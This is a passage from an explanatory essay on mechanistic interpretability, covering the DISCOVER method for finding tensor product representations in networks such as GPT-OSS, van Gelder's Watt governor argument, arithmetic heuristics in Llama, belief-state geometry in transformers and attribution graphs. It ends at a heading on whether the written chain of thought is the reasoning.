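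Whether this meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was controversial from the start. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that it doesn't. They objected, roughly, that unlike a written sentence, which contains its words, a tensor product vector needn't contain the vectors that went into it, as the untidy example shows. If the vector for cats isn't there, they argued, it can't cause anything. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) mentions an extensive debate about Smolensky's model and several others, and judges that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. One reply is that a later layer can recover the vector for cats with just a matrix multiplication, which layers perform all the time. Researchers can test whether a trained network's behaviour depends on such parts.

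### How DISCOVER looks for this structure in a trained network

Smolensky described how to design a network that represents structure. In 1990 he thought the learning methods of the time were probably too weak for a network to learn such representations of language by itself. Ordinary networks now do learn them, according to McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) first applied their method, DISCOVER, to recurrent networks, an older type that processes its input one item at a time.

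The 2026 work introduces the method with a small recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. The network's encoder reads a list such as Q M Z and produces a single activation of 64 numbers. Its decoder receives only this activation and writes Z M Q. The activation must therefore encode both the letters and their order, and DISCOVER tests whether it encodes them as a tensor product representation.

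The researchers start by choosing a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the positions that the network distinguishes. They compared five schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from the end | third from the end | second from the end | last |
| Bidirectional | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
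| Neighbours | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and the end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

Next, they fit the formula to the network. Each letter and each role gets a vector of 20 numbers, so each bound pair is a matrix with 400 entries. W compresses the sum of these matrices to 64 numbers. Training adjusts the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's result for each list is as close as possible to the encoder's activation for the same list. The encoder and decoder don't change.

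The researchers then replace the encoder with the formula. They use it to calculate a vector for a new list and pass that vector to the decoder, which has previously received only activations from the encoder. The approximation accuracy is the share of new lists for which the decoder writes the whole answer correctly.

This substitution could easily fail, because the formula is very restrictive. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vectors for four lists have to satisfy this equation:

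E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)

Subtracting the vector for Q S removes Q from first place, and adding the vector for V S puts V there. The two contributions of S cancel. The design of an ordinary network doesn't guarantee that its activations will satisfy such equations.

### Networks that copy, reverse and interleave letters

McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the reversing network, and all ten answered every test list correctly. Bidirectional roles gave an approximation accuracy of at least 99.98% for every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, and left-to-right roles did poorly, which makes sense for a network that has to begin with the last letter. The bag-of-words scheme, which ignores order, also did poorly.

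They repeated the test with four types of network, including a standard transformer, on three tasks: copying a list of up to six letters, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. A standard transformer has a separate activation for each letter, so each activation may need to hold only one. They therefore also built a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder can use only the activation at the first letter. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 0.99 for every combination of network and task except the bottleneck transformer on reversing, where it was 0.973.

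The formula doesn't seem to succeed simply because it has many numbers to adjust, since the neighbour scheme, with 729 roles, always did worse than the bidirectional scheme, with only 21. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, so that their original order didn't matter, the bag-of-words scheme worked well. This suggests that DISCOVER doesn't find order in every network regardless of the task.

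A good fit is weaker evidence about which roles a network uses. If a network represented only left-to-right positions, bidirectional roles would still fit it perfectly, since they contain that information and more. McCoy and colleagues say that identifying the network's own roles would require removing everything unnecessary from the formula. They didn't try this, because they wanted to know whether networks use tensor product representations at all.

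### Whole sentences at the full stop

No activation in a language model is designated to represent the whole sentence. The researchers guessed that the activation at the full stop might do this, since the full stop is the first token after all the words in the sentence and its activation can draw on all of them. They collected full-stop activations from five layers in each of seven models with publicly available weights, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b.

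To find out what these activations contain, they trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the preceding text from the activation alone. It always reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" correctly. It typically reproduced the whole list in more than 85% of cases for lists of three to five nouns, and typically got every word right in more than half of cases for sentences with more varied syntax. The researchers then used DISCOVER to replace the activations with vectors from the formula, and checked whether the same transformer could still reconstruct the text.

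It could, given suitable roles. For simple sentences, the roles of subject, verb and object gave perfect accuracy. For lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real activations. For the more complex sentences, McCoy and colleagues compared bidirectional roles with syntactic ones, which specify a word's place in a parse tree. The bidirectional roles did much better, even when the researchers trained new small transformers to produce a parse of the sentence instead of the sentence itself. So the activations at full stops seem to record mainly word order, which is a kind of structure but not the grammatical structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

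A successful reconstruction, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the language model itself uses the information. To test that, the researchers had to give the formula's vectors back to a language model and see how it behaved.

### GPT-OSS on six symbolic tasks

They did this with GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It had to solve arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 * 3, choose the conclusion that follows from two premises, and work out what a short Python program returns. In three further tasks, it had to turn an English sentence into the passive, the present tense, or a yes/no question. It got 76% of the logic problems right, 94% of the passive sentences, and more than 96% of the problems in each of the other tasks.

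For each task, McCoy and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each of 25 layers. They then replaced the activations in every layer at all of a problem's tokens, except those in wording shared by every problem. GPT-OSS had to produce its answer from the replacements. The instructions and the answer tokens the model generated kept their original activations.

The most successful role scheme treated each activation as encoding its own token and all earlier ones, with roles defined by the task. In "The spy helped the poet", the activation at "poet" would contain "spy" in a role that means roughly "subject noun, relative to the object noun". In the programming task, one position was the second letter of the list stored in the variable x. With these roles, accuracy on every task stayed very close to the unmodified model's, and the largest average gap was 2.36%, in arithmetic. Schemes in which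 each activation encodes only its own token did worse, which suggests that GPT-OSS combines information about several tokens in one activation.

The result is impressive partly because the researchers replaced so much at once. If GPT-OSS had relied on some other property of these activations, its accuracy should have dropped. But a program the researchers wrote assigned each word its role before they applied the formula, so the experiment doesn't explain how GPT-OSS finds the subject of a sentence or connects a variable to its list.

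The experiment also provides much less evidence about the intermediate steps of a solution than about how GPT-OSS represents a problem while solving it. For the problem −2 + 3 * −4, the formula adds up a contribution from each number in its place, but has no separate contribution for −12, the product that a person would work out first. Since the model still gets most such problems right, it may compute the product later, at the tokens whose activations the researchers left alone.

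### Changing one part of a structure

If an activation is a sum of bound pairs, we can change one pair without changing the others. In the example with cats and dogs, we could subtract dogs ⊗ object from the matrix and add cats ⊗ object. The result has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), which is the code for "cats chase cats". *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) introduced this kind of intervention, called constituent surgery. The researchers take the pairs from the fitted formula but apply the edit to the network's own activation. An edit typically changes every number in the activation by a calculated amount, so the researchers don't have to assume that the network stores a word in one particular place.

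McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS and counted how often the model then gave the correct answer to the edited problem. The average was 90.3%. In the problem −2 + 3 * −4, for example, they replaced the 3 with an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In the programming task, changing which function the program calls worked in 95 of 100 cases.

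They could also keep a word and change its role. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model then responded as if the economists had been polite. Moving an adjective worked in 98% of cases. Moving a whole relative clause worked in 95.8%, although it required many edits and the model sometimes had to change a verb in the clause from singular to plural.

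A further experiment tested whether these edits only move words to a different place in the sequence. It compared edits that respected the structure of the sentence with edits that respected only word order, and only the first kind had high accuracy. GPT-OSS therefore appears to use grammatical roles for these tasks, although its code at full stops is mostly linear. The two results are compatible, since the full stop is just one token and the other tokens may carry more syntax.

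Editing the activations at a word was usually almost enough to replace it with another word. To move a word to a different role, the researchers also had to edit the activations at other tokens, and accuracy dropped substantially if they didn't. So the identity of a word seems to be fairly local in GPT-OSS, while its role in the structure is spread over several tokens.

This is stronger evidence for symbolic structure than a successful probe, and it bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection. The bound pairs may not be visible in an activation, but changing one changes the answer as we would expect if the model had that part. This evidence does not establish whether the model follows the same rule each time it uses such a part.

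### Words in roles that DISCOVER has not seen

Much of this has another explanation that involves no syntax. A network might have one vector for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object, with no common part for "cats". Adding such vectors would still distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", and a researcher could still subtract one and add another. Fitting the formula doesn't rule this out, because W can be flexible enough to give each pairing of word and role its own vector.

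To test for this, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, they used lists with C in other places and lists with other letters in third place, but no list with C in third place. The network itself had seen all these combinations in training. The formula should be able to predict the network's activation for C in third place if the network binds fillers to roles in a regular way, but not if every pair has an unrelated vector.

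Some correct answers would still come from elimination. If a list of six letters has three unfamiliar pairs, a network without regular binding could at best place the three familiar letters and guess the arrangement of the others. Three letters can go into three places in 3! = 6 ways, so the guess is right one time in six. The baseline for n unfamiliar pairs is 1/n!. For a single pair it is 1, because only one letter and one place are left over, so the test is informative only with more than one unfamiliar pair.

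Average accuracy with several unfamiliar pairs was well above the baseline for all the letter networks except the standard transformer on the interleaving task, though some other results varied a lot between runs. The formula also did substantially better than the baseline for the full stops of all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. As a check, the researchers built networks with known codes, and DISCOVER predicted unfamiliar pairs only when the code had regular binding.

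Arithmetic is the weakest case for the hypothesis, since it also had the largest gap in the substitution test. Edits to numbers were highly accurate, which shows that GPT-OSS keeps the numbers separate enough to change one at a time. But it may not have a general way of combining a number with its place in the expression. For the other tasks, the phrase-book explanation looks hard to defend as a complete account.

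### Approximate symbols

These results bear on the debate over the language of thought. McCoy and colleagues think they count against the traditional eliminative view, which holds that the success of networks makes symbols unnecessary in a theory of thought. But they don't accept the traditional implementational view either, which Fodor and Pylyshyn held and which says that a network can behave like a symbol system only by being one underneath. They favour limitivism, Smolensky's position that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them.

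Their main evidence is that the formula works very well but not perfectly. On average, about one in ten edits to GPT-OSS failed, whereas a true symbol system would have made no such errors. They also report that the small transformer reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from GPT-OSS's middle-layer activations at the full stop. It reconstructed 96% from the formula's imitations of those activations, even though it had trained only on the originals. The researchers take this to mean that the originals contain an imprecise version of a symbolic code, which the formula cleans up.

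That interpretation seems reasonable, but it leaves open whether the formula removed noise or information that the model uses for something other than recalling the words. The researchers suspect that the deviations from exact symbols may help networks handle the fuzzy, statistical side of language. Smolensky similarly wrote in 1990 that using networks merely to implement symbolic systems would leave those systems as brittle as before. He thought that the information a network processes often has a useful symbolic description, but that the processing is mostly not a series of symbol manipulations.

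A short symbolic program could solve all of the tasks, and the problems were short and came from templates, so it's perhaps not surprising to find symbolic structure there. The DISCOVER experiments of 2026 depended on people supplying the roles, and in open-ended text nobody knows in advance what the roles should be. In the 2019 work on role learning, a network found its own roles, but for a much simpler system than a language model.

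The major rival vector codes for symbolic structure are all special cases of the general formula, so we can't tell from a good fit which of them a network uses. McCoy and colleagues also don't claim that networks ever compute a tensor product. They compare their work to describing the structure of a complete feather rather than studying how feathers grow. They give an unusually precise account of some states but leave the process that produces those states to other researchers.

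Systematicity, the ability that symbols were supposed to explain, is also a puzzle, because networks often handle familiar words badly in unfamiliar positions. In a 2020 experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks translated sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. This is close to the gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said no native speaker has.

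McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop regular codes only for the combinations in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that learns a table of word vectors. The vectors have a regular structure, so that king − man + woman is close to queen. But if "queen" had never occurred in the training text, the table would have no sensible vector for it, however regular the others were. DISCOVER's test with unfamiliar pairs can't detect this problem, because the pairs were new to the formula but not to the network. If the suggestion is right, a network can have the kind of structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for and still not be systematic.

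## Explaining reasoning by circuits, algorithms and trajectories

DISCOVER can show that an activation contains "spy" as the subject of a sentence, but not how the network put it there. Researchers who start from the process think it is more important to explain how. Some philosophers, whose best-known example is a steam engine, go further and doubt that explaining an intelligent system requires listing what it represents.

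### The Watt governor

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder describes two ways to keep a steam engine at a constant speed while its load and steam pressure vary. A computer could repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the throttle valve, and then move it. It would store a number for each of these quantities, and we could explain how it works by saying what the numbers represent.

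James Watt's governor, from the late eighteenth century, has no such steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the valve, which lets in less steam as they rise, so the engine slows down again. This equation describes the motion of the arms:

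d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n depends on the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction. The first term represents the rotation that swings the arms outwards, the second the gravity that pulls them down, and the third the friction that slows them. Another equation gives the engine's speed, which depends on θ through the valve. The arms and the engine influence each other all the time, so there are no separate stages of measuring, calculating and acting. Van Gelder suggests that thinking may work like this too. If so, equations for how the whole system changes would explain it better than a series of stored statements.

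Van Gelder objects to the obvious reply that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, because the two correspond only when the governor has settled. The equation then reduces to cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 57° if the spindle turns at 6 radians per second (just under one full turn), and at about 66° if it turns at 7. If the load suddenly drops, the engine speeds up before the arms have risen, so for a moment the angle is too small for the engine's speed.

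The philosopher William Bechtel answered in 1998 that the angle is still a representation, because it stands in for the speed in a form that the valve can use. This seems right, since the angle meets both of the criteria that Chalmers discusses, information and use, and a thermometer that lags behind the weather still represents the temperature. But the reply doesn't help anyone who wants sentence-like states, since an angle has no subject or predicate. Most of the explanation also still comes from the equation. With too little friction, a governor can make an engine speed up and slow down repeatedly, and we couldn't predict that from knowing what the angle represents alone.

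### Looking for known algorithms in Llama

A transformer computes in discrete layers, so it's easier to describe as a series of steps than a governor is. Eberle and colleagues want researchers to look for the algorithms behind those steps. They define an algorithm as a finite set of rules or operations that turn inputs into outputs. Their programme, AlgEval, would build a library of reusable primitives, such as copying a token or retrieving a stored association. The library would also include simple tasks that require these primitives and the mechanisms that carry them out. Researchers would then study how models combine the primitives, and remove them one at a time to see what fails.

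They also think researchers should begin with a hypothesis and not simply look through a network for patterns. In their case study, the hypotheses came from textbook search methods. They told two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, how the rooms of an imaginary building connect, starting from the lobby, and asked whether a given path was valid. Breadth-first search would examine every room one step from the lobby before going further, while depth-first search would follow one branch to its end and then go back.

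If each layer performs one step of a search, the rooms considered in that step might have especially similar activations in that layer. Eberle and colleagues therefore identified the most similar pair of rooms in each layer and compared the resulting sequence with every possible run of breadth-first and depth-first search. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search in the right order, and 24% matched depth-first search. The larger model gave similar results. In the smaller model, the last token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of the 32 layers, and to rooms on the incorrect path in three. Attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14. The researchers concluded that the models probably separate the goal from its competitors gradually rather than searching exhaustively.

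This is weak evidence about what the models do instead. A model that considers several rooms in the same layer would also match poorly, because the comparison allows only one pair per layer. The researchers didn't change any activations, so the attention might not have influenced the answer.

### A transformer that climbs a tree backwards

A much smaller network gave a clearer result. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees of 16 numbered nodes. The prompt listed the tree's edges, each as a parent followed by its child, then the goal and the root. The model had to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. It could not write out intermediate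 reasoning, so it had to find each next node within a single pass.

Suppose the path is 3, 8, 12, 6, and the root 3 also has another child, 5. Working forward from 3, the model would have to choose between 8 and 5 without knowing which of them leads to 6. Working backward is easier because every node has only one parent, and this is what the model does:

| Layer | What the attention head does |
|---|---|
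| 1 | Copies each parent to the position of its child, and copies the goal, 6, to the last position |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends in 6 and copies its parent, 12, to the last position |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends in 12 and copies 8 |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends in 8 and copies 3, the root |

The model has now connected the goal to the root and can output 8 as the next node. Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "deduction heads" for the heads that climb the tree. Since layer 1 prepares the edges, the model can climb at most five edges in the remaining five layers.

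For longer paths, the model climbs from several nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at register tokens, which are tokens, such as commas, that it no longer needs for anything else. If the last position holds the path from B through C to the goal, and a register token holds the path from A through E to B, the model can join them at B.

When this is not enough either, the last two layers apply a heuristic. Their heads attend to all edges except those that start at the current node. For each of these edges, they lower the score of the child and raise the score of the parent. A child of the current node that has children of its own therefore ends up with a higher score, and a node without children with a lower one. For most other nodes the two effects roughly cancel. The model thus avoids dead ends one step ahead without having located the goal.

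The researchers tested each part of this account. A probe at a child's position identified the whole edge with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. To test the climbing, they used causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as equivalent. They hypothesized that the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal and nothing else that matters, so its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. When they made such swaps for each head, the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. They also replaced the register tokens' activations with those from other trees, which had no effect up to a distance of four edges, very little at five, and a significant effect beyond that.

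These tests are good evidence for the process account and for its claims about what each layer's output represents. But the network is tiny and was never trained on ordinary language. The researchers also made the task easier to analyse by giving each node different tokens as a parent and as a child, and by studying only prompts that listed the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards.

Later work has confirmed that depth limits this kind of reasoning. Pan and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems in which the number of consecutive steps grows with the input, and experiments in which models with too few layers failed at particular multi-step questions. Writing out the steps is one way around the limit. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies whether even a one-layer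 transformer can learn the same path-finding task this way. To produce the path from root to goal, the model has to write the path from goal to root and then reverse it.

In large models, researchers have found stages more often than complete algorithms. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both follow the rule ABBA. They trained a probe to recognise the rules with one set of words and tested it on another. The probe worked best in the middle layers, where the words themselves became harder to read. Most of the attention heads that seemed to combine information, rather than just pass it on, were also in the middle layers. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. The work locates a stage where models form abstract rules but doesn't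 identify the procedure that forms them.

### One subtraction by many small rules

Language models might not learn anything as tidy as backward chaining when the task is more familiar. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four general-purpose models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their main example, Llama3-8B, receives every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits.

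To find the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for another sum, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. For 226 − 68, the first MLP layer adds facts about each number at that number's position, for example that it is greater than 100 or ends in 8. Three attention heads then copy the information about 226, the minus sign and 68 to the equals sign. From about the middle of the network, MLP neurons at that position raise the scores of possible answers. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit accounted for about 96% of the model's performance (a faithfulness of 0.96), averaged over the four basic operations.

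Each of these neurons follows a crude rule. A neuron in layer 24, for instance, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. In the table, we combine it with three hypothetical neurons of kinds that the researchers found, and let each neuron add one point to every answer that fits its rule:

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
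| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result is between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dividing the result by 3 leaves 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

No single rule identifies 158, but it gets the most points from all the rules combined. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They found that about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for each operation, and that 91% of these neurons fitted one of their rule types. The types include ranges, remainders, digit patterns and sums with two identical numbers.

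Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the sums that fitted the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced accuracy on other sums by less. The researchers could also predict from the rules which neurons mattered for a particular sum, and switching those off reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of others. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the rules appeared gradually and were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic.

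The researchers conclude that the models use a bag of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised list of sums. A bag of heuristics is still an algorithm by Eberle and colleagues' definition, because it's a finite set of rules that turns inputs into outputs, but it isn't the short, general procedure that the word suggests. A neuron that responds when the result is between 150 and 180 also depends on an approximate subtraction, and the rule doesn't explain how the model performed it.

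Later work partly fills this gap. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that models represent numbers on a helix. Numbers can be added as angles. On a dial with ten positions, for example, 7 is seven tenths of a turn and 5 is five tenths. Together they make one full turn and two tenths, which lands on 2, the last digit of 12. The helix's long axis can represent a number's approximate size. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), models build the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b, and the helix is causally involved in addition.

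The algorithmic and heuristic explanations of arithmetic seem largely compatible, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) still describes a dispute between them. The slowly changing part of the code could supply the range rules, and the dial could supply the rules about last digits and remainders. Nikankin and colleagues hold that heuristics use such periodic features, which were already known in 2024, but that these features are only part of the mechanism.

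Other findings complicate the idea of a single bag. Researchers have found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that receive a three-digit number as one token. When models make errors in adding ten-digit numbers, they tend to be off by one, which *Close enough?* attributes to noise that pushes an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits. This suggests the models do something like carrying, but with approximate quantities instead of exact symbols.

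### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A text can often continue in more than one way, so a good predictor has to keep track of probabilities. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) worked out what such a predictor should represent, then looked for it in trained transformers.

They generated training data with hidden Markov models, which are machines that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One simple machine emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and starts again. Someone who sees only the digits may not know where the machine is in this cycle. An ideal observer therefore has a belief state η, which lists the probability of each hidden state. After a new token x, the observer updates it by Bayes' rule:

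η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

The matrix T(x) contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that each of the three hidden states has probability ⅓ and the observer sees a 1. The machine can't have been about to emit its fixed 0. It may have been about to emit its fixed 1, which has probability ⅓, or a random digit that turned out to be 1, which has probability ⅓ × ½ = ⅙. The total is ½, and dividing by it gives ⅔ and ⅓. In the first case the machine will emit a random digit next, and in the second case it will emit the fixed 0. If the next token is a 0, we can repeat the calculation from there:

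| Tokens seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The first, third and fourth rows represent different beliefs that give the same prediction for the next token. After seeing 0, 1, the observer knows that a random digit comes next and then a 0, while in the other two rows the token after next is uncertain. A network that discarded this difference would make worse predictions later, even though we train it only to predict the next token.

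If a machine has three hidden states, we can draw each belief about its current state as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For a machine called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3's output and fitted a linear map from its final 64-number activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations formed the same fractal. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map wasn't imposing the pattern.

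For another machine, in which different beliefs often gave the same next-token prediction, no single layer contained all the beliefs, but the layers' combined activations did. Distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

Such a state, for example the point (⅓, 0, ⅔), is more exact than most sentences, but it has no subject, no predicate and no parts that recur in other roles. Chalmers could still include it in a thought log, since it assigns a credence of ⅔ to the proposition that a random digit comes next. Someone who thinks that reasoning requires syntax would have to either deny that updating this point is reasoning or find the syntax somewhere else.

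Shai and colleagues didn't test how the network updates its beliefs. This is puzzling because Bayes' rule computes each belief from the previous one, whereas an attention layer processes all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They found that attention treats each earlier token as independent evidence. It starts from the belief an observer would have before seeing any tokens, then adds the correction that each token would justify on its own. In one network, a token's influence was multiplied by 0.55 with each step further back, as their theory predicted.

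Adding up separate corrections can't give the right belief in general. In our example, the corrections for 1 and then 0 give (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) instead of (½, ½, 0), and a probability can't be negative. The activations of the real networks also formed the wrong fractal after the attention layer, and something close to the right one only after the MLP layer. A researcher who looked only at the final state would have seen Bayesian beliefs and might have assumed that the network used a Bayesian procedure, but it computes nearly the same result in a different way.

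The 2024 networks were small and trained only on data from hidden Markov models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the result to six ordinary open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They prompted them with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the relevant part of an activation with an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse, but a replacement based on the right belief did not. So models can form belief states while reading a prompt, without special training.

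However, strings of three letters are very different from ordinary text, and in a realistic setting a full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) also cites a warning that models can pass standard tests for a world model and still have incoherent states.

Activations also change over a longer period when a model writes out its reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, found that activations shift steadily on reasoning tasks, and that with well-trained models a probe reads the right answer from them more accurately at the end than at the start. Wang proposes to study latent trajectories of this sort as the reasoning itself.

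### How to build an attribution graph

Most of these explanations required researchers to design a task and study one network's response to it for a long time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced a more general method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It produces an attribution graph, which maps the computation behind a single output to a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used the method on the Dallas question and found an intermediate step representing Texas.

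The method starts by training a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder substitutes for the MLP layers, because a neuron in a large model often responds to several unrelated things. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Its units, called features, therefore stand in for part of the computation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

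The transcoder doesn't imitate the MLP layers perfectly. To correct for this, the researchers run the original model on the prompt they want to explain, measure the difference between the MLP outputs and the transcoder's at each point, and add it back as an error term. They also copy the attention weights from this run and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.

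With the attention weights fixed, features influence one another in a simple way. The strength of the edge from an active feature s to a later feature t is

edge(s → t) = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

where the weight adds up all the direct routes from s to t. Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a feature that promotes "Austin", and a "capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5. Their edges are 2 and 1.5, and together they contribute 3.5 to the later feature's input.

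A complete graph has too many nodes to read. The researchers work backward from the output, calculate each node's direct and indirect contribution, and delete the least influential nodes and edges. They report that this can remove about nine tenths of the nodes while losing only about a fifth of the explained influence. They then label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, group similar features, and check the graph by changing those features in the original model.

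For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5. This agrees well with the range and last-digit rules found by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied a different model with a different method.

Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph can't explain them. For Brinkmann's transformer, a graph could show the number 12 moving from an edge to the last position, but it would leave out the essential step, in which the head picks out the one edge that ends in 6. The error terms are unexplained by definition, and without them the best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Even a transcoder that predicts every output correctly might use a different mechanism from the original's, which is why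 the researchers need the interventions.

### Whether large models have short explanations

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some critics expect such limited success to remain normal. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much simpler model. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over another. A model's reasoning may not consist of steps people could follow.

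The commentary also cites past work at Google DeepMind. A team there spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, researchers at the company deprioritized work on sparse autoencoders after disappointing results.

One reply is that a long description can contain a short procedure. A list of every city and its state is long, but the instruction for using it, "find the state, then find its capital", is short. Many of a model's terabytes may hold such lists. The reply works for Brinkmann's transformer, where one rule for climbing a tree covers millions of possible trees. It works less well for arithmetic, where the types of rule fit on a page but the circuit for each operation needs thousands of neurons.

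Eberle and colleagues hope that models reuse a limited number of primitives, which researchers could learn once and recognise in many tasks, just as a programmer doesn't need to study sorting again for every new program. Whether large models do this is an open question, and the paper's own case study on search didn't find a familiar algorithm. Eberle and colleagues doubt that other AI systems could explain the models instead, since designing rigorous tests probably requires better reasoning than models had in 2025. That judgement may become outdated, but an explanation that only a machine can follow still wouldn't give people the understanding they wanted.

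The commentary's objection about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation leaves out unusual cases, and those are often the ones where a system does something dangerous. Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more heuristics applied to the sums Llama3-8B got wrong than to the sums it got right, but their total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on the sums it got wrong. Someone who knew the heuristics but not their exact strengths could explain why the model is usually right, but would struggle to predict when it will be wrong.

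The commentary recommends studying representations spread across many neurons, and changing them to make models more honest or harder to attack. This is a kind of state account, and it may well be more practical for those purposes. But a researcher who found only the final beliefs in Piotrowski's networks would have been wrong about how the networks reached them.

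## Whether the written chain of thought is the reasoning

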